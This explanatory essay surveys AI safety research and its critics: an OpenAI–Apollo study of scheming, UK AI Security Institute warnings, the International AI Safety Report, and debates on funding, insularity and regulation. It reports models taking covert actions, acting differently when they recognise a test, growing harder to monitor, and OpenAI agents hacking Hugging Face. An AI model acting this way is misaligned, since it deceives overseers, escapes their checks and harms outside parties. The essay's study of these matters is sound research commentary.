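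OpenAI and Apollo tested the second possibility by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being in a test and decreased when they added them. This controlled experiment shows that recognising a test affects the models' behaviour. The models also mentioned tests more often after the training, so some of the thirtyfold improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. Deception in realistic conversations fell by only about half, which is consistent with this, although OpenAI measured it differently and does not fully understand the gap.

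The joint study did less well on language and theory. The word "deliberate" still attributes an intention to the models, and the researchers had to trust the models' written reasoning to identify it. OpenAI also explains scheming by analogy with a dishonest stock trader, a kind of comparison Summerfield and colleagues had warned about. But the company says it has no evidence that deployed models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming.

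Eastern Eye reports that in 2026 the institute described one of its own tests as the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting. Because there was no explicit prompt, the main objection to Apollo's nudge does not apply. But this was one striking episode, and by the standard the institute's scientists had set a year earlier, it shows that such behaviour can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. The institute has also reported that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

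### What the institute told the Prime Minister

The institute has also given the government an overall judgement about loss of control. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, at the end of November 2026, and the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The institute remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

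Part of the evidence was a measurement, similar to METR's, of the length of hacking task AI could complete alone. The institute had found that this length was doubling every eight months. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months makes tasks about 2.8 times longer in a year, compared with about 5.3 times for doubling every five months.

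These figures support the first half of the conclusion, that abilities are growing quickly. In support of the second half, the institute wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the techniques will fail, or how likely failure is. The directors' phrase "highly uncertain" is consistent with this. Burnham repeated the phrase to the committee but also said, more firmly, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

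### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a review of the science, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The panel's members and outside reviewers from companies, universities and campaign groups comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the text.

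The first edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. The second edition, as AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* paraphrases it, concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release. OpenAI and Apollo's experiment directly supports that warning.

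This assessment does not support MIRI's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, but it also gives no reason to dismiss the risk from later systems. It also dates quickly. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face after it was published, and by November the British institute thought that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

People often compare the report with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Both summarise existing research, and neither tells governments which policies to adopt. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* confirms that the AI report makes no specific policy recommendations. The report and the IPCC's work differ most in how much control governments have over them.

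| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Governments involved | 195 members | 29 countries with panel members |
| Governments' power over the text | They approve the summary line by line | Their nominees advise, and the writers decide |
| Time between full editions | Five to seven years | About a year |

The IPCC's line-by-line approval is slow and lets any government try to weaken a sentence it dislikes, but governments then find it hard to disown a summary their own delegates have accepted. The AI report's writers can be quicker and blunter, but no government has committed itself to their conclusions. The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI anyway, since a report begun five years ago would have started before ChatGPT existed.

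The IPCC also assigns fixed probability ranges to words such as "unlikely", which means between 0 and 33 per cent. This works when the evidence narrows the range of estimates. For an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, "unlikely" would cover the estimates of ten of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, which range from 0.00002 to 30 per cent. Describing the camps, as the first edition did, conveys more about such a disagreement than a single calibrated word would.

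The report has close ties to Britain's AI Security Institute, which is one reason to question its independence. The institute provides the report's secretariat, and Bengio sits on the institute's advisory board. Britain's AI minister also praised the second edition in the press release that announced it, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Bengio has warned about extinction for years and endorsed MIRI's book. If these ties had shaped the conclusions, one would expect an alarming verdict on loss of control, but the verdict is restrained. They could still have influenced which subjects get the most space.

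The report covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on emerging risks, so it gives little attention to narrower systems that already affect people's lives, such as the healthcare algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. For loss of control, its reliance on published research is a more serious limitation. Its panel of 100 experts could not use evidence that companies keep private, and had to work with the same scheming experiments that the institute's scientists had criticised for lacking control conditions.

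## Scholars and political critics on the field as a whole

Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on scheming and partly blamed the close-knit group that produced it. Social scientists had already been studying that group, and politicians have since attacked it. These critics focus more on who belongs to the field, who pays for it and which harms it leaves for others to address than on any one experiment.

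### An ethnography of AI safety

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting people at AI events who worried about superintelligence, a close-knit group on the margins of academic discussion. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving such people large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton decided to study what they were building with the money.

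The resulting paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), calls AI safety an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four ways the community shapes its members and ideas: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize contests. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community is also shaping how companies, universities and governments think about AI.

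Ahmed added in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that most recruits had studied computing, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they had read the same few books. The community had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. Its members posted research on forums without peer review. Because they thought the matter urgent, they quickly built on one another's posts, so an idea could support much further work before anyone outside the community had checked it.

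The money also reached people who did not share the ideas. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed described computer science professors who used Future Fund grants to buy a semester free of teaching and never asked what the funder wanted. When Ahmed presented the work at Princeton, the philosopher Molly Crockett asked whether the field had disclosure rules like those for research funded by tobacco companies. Ahmed had instead seen forum posts suggesting that people leave out a project's links to effective altruism.

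A community like this should catch mistakes its members disagree about more easily than ones they share. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament offers some support for this, since the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. But the members agree less than an outsider might expect. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, who were divided on how AI might cause a catastrophe and what would prevent it. When asked about the field's mistakes, some of them named its insularity too.

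Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers escaped academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A reader replied that most people trained by MATS publish at the main machine-learning conferences. If that is right, Ahmed's description of research without peer review fits the field's forums better than its younger technical researchers.

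The ethnography also came out of a close-knit group. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, wanted to publish papers about power in AI that had been hard to publish elsewhere. Metcalf told Hendrix that reviewers at other venues had found such papers too negative about the computing community. The contributors therefore reviewed one another's work. Safety researchers had a similar reason for starting their own forums.

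### Two research communities

Many of the field's critics work in *AI ethics*, which studies harms from systems already in use, such as biased hiring software, and who should be held responsible for them. Two studies have measured how far apart AI ethics and AI safety are.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with only one paper.

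| Collaborations | Share within the same field |
|---|---|
| Involving a safety author | 73.5% |
| Involving an ethics author | 68.2% |
| All | 83.1% |

The last figure is higher than the other two because a collaboration across the fields counts against both groups' rates but only once in the total. If these authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about 51 per cent of collaborations would have been within a single field, so the separation is real. Five per cent of papers supply more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the overall share of collaborations within a single field to 90.7 per cent.

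But 51 per cent of the authors in the network had published on both subjects. The three percentages are exactly consistent if every author belongs to one side or the other, so the calculation must have either dropped the authors who had published on both or assigned them to a side. Either way, the headline figure describes a split between specialists and doesn't show how many regular authors publish on both subjects.

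The other study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. It covered 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both.

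| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence, with separate agendas | 72 |
| Bridging, with shared problems | 59 |
| Confrontation | 32 |

Confrontation was more common in ethics papers, while coexistence and bridge-building were both more common in safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they also count papers that never mention the other field. Someone writing about errors in image recognition has no particular reason to discuss extinction, so the 95.4 per cent figure measures how often papers leave the other field out, and most of those omissions are probably not deliberate. The study also found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance.

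*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review by the same pair, questions whether AI safety is mainly about extinction. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed up citations from influential papers, and read the 383 papers that met their criteria. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make today's models fail. Others covered deliberate attacks on models, safe exploration by learning systems, and monitoring.

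The result depends heavily on the search. Its terms included "robust", which brings in much ordinary engineering by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. It also left out the forums, where Ahmed's subjects did much of their work. Ahmed's team and the review can both be right, because they used the same name for different groups of people.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss what the term should cover. The simplest definition includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, so work on bias qualifies as much as work on scheming. They note that safety organisations often talk as if only catastrophes counted. A narrow definition helps an organisation focus, but it becomes misleading when a government asks for advice on "AI safety" and hears only from people who study catastrophic risks.

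### Ideology and distraction

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to build artificial general intelligence to the ideas of seven movements, and link those ideas to eugenics. This criticism goes much further than the charge that the field is insular. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for the movements, which are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them hope that technology will radically improve human beings or replace them with something better, and that our descendants will settle space. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, introduces the paper that makes this argument.

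Torres spent ten years in the movement, partly working on AI safety, and explained the argument to Hendrix. Google and Microsoft invest in AI for profit, but in Torres's account the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic first took up general AI because of these ideologies, so the people warning about the technology helped to start the race. MIRI's history gives this some support, since its founders originally wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible. Torres also objects to the term "existential catastrophe". If it includes losing humanity's potential, somebody has to define that potential, and Torres thinks a small group of mostly white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley has done so for everybody else.

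In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that machines can match human minds and that the future will soon be very strange. Brennan compares this to the common ground a medieval peasant would notice between Republicans and Democrats. But Brennan says Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, though many people worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since people who believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years will prioritise it, while those who don't will worry more about climate change.

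Brennan is right about extinction. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause it by 2100. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 31 million expected deaths, not counting future people or digital minds. Someone who rejects longtermism entirely could still find that alarming if they accept the forecast, which is open to dispute.

Torres has a stronger case on the other half of the definition. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report disagreed widely about whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which is largely an ethical question. So part of Carlsmith's estimate rests on values that forecasters cannot check, and other people might reasonably want a say in them.

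The more practical complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial that asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That justifies giving extinction some attention, but it doesn't establish how much attention to take from other problems.

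Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after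 correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

This is good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out the public's other worries. Critics are usually more concerned about money and legislators' time, which, unlike worry, are scarce. Ahmed told Hendrix that policymakers who spend their time on speculative risks put off problems with solutions they could test now. An experiment on newspaper readers can't settle that. Testing it would require comparing what legislatures and funders did before and after the warnings became prominent, and even then it would be hard to separate the effects of the warnings from those of ChatGPT's arrival.

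### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which greatly changed the world over decades and under human control. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged buildings and jobs around them, which took about 40 years. Testing and regulation slow adoption more when the use is more dangerous.

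Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI's effects arrive gradually, governments can mostly respond as problems appear, by strengthening hospitals, computer networks and elections against attack. They call this approach *resilience*. They oppose drastic measures aimed at a hypothetical superintelligence, such as restricting who may build advanced models, because these concentrate power in a few hands and make society more fragile if any of those holding it makes a mistake.

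In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the literature on existential risk and reached a related conclusion. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how institutions embed AI, because any future must develop from those arrangements.

This view fits the AI industry poorly, because AI companies adopt new models almost at once. They do not have to wait for hospitals or courts to change before using a new model to write code and run experiments. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic happened where the barriers to adoption are lowest. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* shows that outsiders doubted what the company said about self-improvement. METR's later findings make it harder to doubt that research has sped up, though they do not show that this will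 lead to runaway acceleration.

A system that escapes control can also do harm without anyone adopting it. Hugging Face had not adopted the OpenAI agents that hacked it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Hugging Face recovered, and that better computer security is the kind of resilience they recommend. They can also point out that the best models still fall short in office work of what Epoch AI's researchers would expect from an employee.

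The slow spread of AI through the economy is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment or explosive growth, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts about what happens inside a laboratory.

### A few funders

Money from one couple's foundation still makes up more than half of the field's philanthropic funding. The same funder chose or paid for several of the outside reviews described earlier, including both reviews of Carlsmith's report. Other donors have given very large sums to single organisations. DAIR quotes Politico's report that a cryptocurrency tycoon donated $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict rules on AI.

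Nobody has to be dishonest for this to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer misses a given flaw 30 per cent of the time. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.3³ ≈ 3 per cent

Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the flaw is one their shared background hides from all of them. The chance that it gets through rises to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³ ≈ 22 per cent

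Hiring one reviewer who learned the subject elsewhere would do more good than hiring ten more of the same kind, which would leave it at 20.

The funders have known about the problem for some time and have tried paying people to disagree with them. When the Future Fund held a prize contest for arguments about AI risk in 2022, it acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions on a cause would admit a mistake, so it arranged for Good Judgment to select a separate jury of superforecasters. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy ran its own contest in 2023 and received 135 entries (Schukraft 2023). It also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded. The superforecasters in that tournament thought AI was much less dangerous than the experts did.

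This counts in the funder's favour, and few foundations do as much. But by the time it awarded the prize, Open Philanthropy had also recommended two grants totalling $6.3 million to the institute, which had previously been an independent critic. A contest also lets the funder choose the question. Open Philanthropy asked when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, so an entrant who thought the money should go to another problem had a harder time fitting the rules.

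The simplest remedy, as Crockett's question implied, is to disclose when a paper's author and reviewer share a funder, so that readers can allow for it. Disclosure also shows where independent reviewers are missing, though it doesn't provide any.

### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. A company can do this by asking for rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 40 per cent.

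On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei also wants laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

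Amodei's motives are hard to infer from the plan. Pausing alone costs Anthropic sales, so a sincere company and a cynical one would both want a law that made rivals pause too. A compulsory wait also tends to preserve companies' relative positions, which benefits the leader. The details of the law would be better evidence of motive. A law that exempts small developers, as California's partly does, is a poor way to hold back start-ups. It also matters who chooses the testers, and whether the rules would bind Anthropic even when it didn't want them to.

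A different version of the charge concerns the nonprofits, whose funders pay for people to work on policy in Washington. Metcalf told Hendrix that charities linked to effective altruism and longtermism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and wondered which other views this was crowding out. Scientific societies have paid for such fellows for decades because legislators have few technical staff. A fellow who answers every question honestly can still affect policy by influencing which questions reach the legislator. Ahmed's point about disclosure applies more strongly here than to a research paper, because an office that relies on a fellow's advice ought to know who is paying for it.

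Critics who allege capture often treat companies and safety organisations as a single lobby. That view has become harder to defend since one of the best-known safety organisations began campaigning against Anthropic.

### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes research, runs a computing cluster, brings new people into the field and campaigns. In May 2023 it released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies, including Amodei, signed it. CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as opening up discussion and showing how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

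It did that very well, but the statement is nearly useless as evidence about the size of the risk, because it gives no probability and proposes no policy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 80 per cent. A list of signatures also can't show what share of experts agree, because it leaves out those who didn't sign.

The second statement, which was much more pointed, came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which the center calls the MisAnthropic Statement, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report more than 1,000 signatories,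 including Nobel laureates and winners of the top prizes in computing and mathematics.

The press release describes CAIS as having "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement. Six days later, CAIS wrote in its own newsletter that it had led the statement. Both can be true, but the press release gives the impression that CAIS joined an existing movement rather than organising one. This is ordinary practice in a campaign, but readers of a research paper would expect to learn straight away who had designed the study.

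Campaigning doesn't make an organisation's experiments wrong, and anyone can check a published test without trusting the people who wrote it. It has more effect on choices outsiders can't see, such as which results to pursue and which to leave unpublished. An organisation that has told investors a company is reckless would find it awkward to publish evidence that the company's precautions work. Readers should therefore give its surprising results more weight than its expected ones. A CAIS report that Anthropic was safer than CAIS had thought, for example, would be valuable evidence.

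Keeping quiet also damages credibility. Critics would reasonably ask why researchers who believed a company might cause a catastrophe said nothing while it raised $81 billion. Some organisations deal with this by dividing the work, so that one group measures and another campaigns. METR's reviews of Anthropic are more useful to both sides because METR mostly limits its claims to what the evidence supports.

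### Proposed norms for safety research

Several of these criticisms are about the field's standards of proof. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles to raise those standards. A success rate of 99.9 per cent is excellent in ordinary AI research, which tries to show that a system can do something, but safety research has to show that a system won't do something, and the remaining 0.1 per cent may be the part that matters. Navaie therefore wants researchers to treat each safety claim as false until it has survived serious attempts to disprove it, including some by people with no connection to its authors.

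To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie scored ten alignment papers.

| Practice | Papers that met the standard |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or limitations | 9 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Discloses enough about methods and materials | 1 |
| Reports results completely | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 |

Ten papers scored by one person is a very small sample, and a larger study with a second scorer is under way. Still, if a quarter of all alignment papers cited independent verification, the chance of finding none in ten would be only about 6 per cent. The measure also understates how much checking takes place, because a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. METR's original paper on time horizons, for example, would get no credit for the outsiders who later reran its analysis. But much of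 this later checking happens on blogs and depends on unpaid readers taking an interest.

To limit secrecy, the code also has four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details without hiding everything. It includes a procedure for settling disputes about what is too dangerous to publish. Similar rules would have helped readers of METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

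Better research norms would answer the complaint that forum posts become accepted knowledge before anybody checks them, and would partly address the British scientists' criticisms of work on scheming. They would do little to address Gebru and Torres's objection, because Gebru and Torres think other people should choose the research questions, and a study can be preregistered, replicated and fully disclosed without changing who chose its question. Better norms also would not settle the question Narayanan and Kapoor raise about how fast AI will spread.

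Researchers also have little reason to be the first to wait for independent replication, because they would publish later than their rivals. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and designed the scoring so that conferences, laboratories and funders could apply it. A funder that supplies half the field's money could solve the problem almost by itself by paying for replications and making disclosure a condition of its grants, but this would give it even more influence over what counts as good research.
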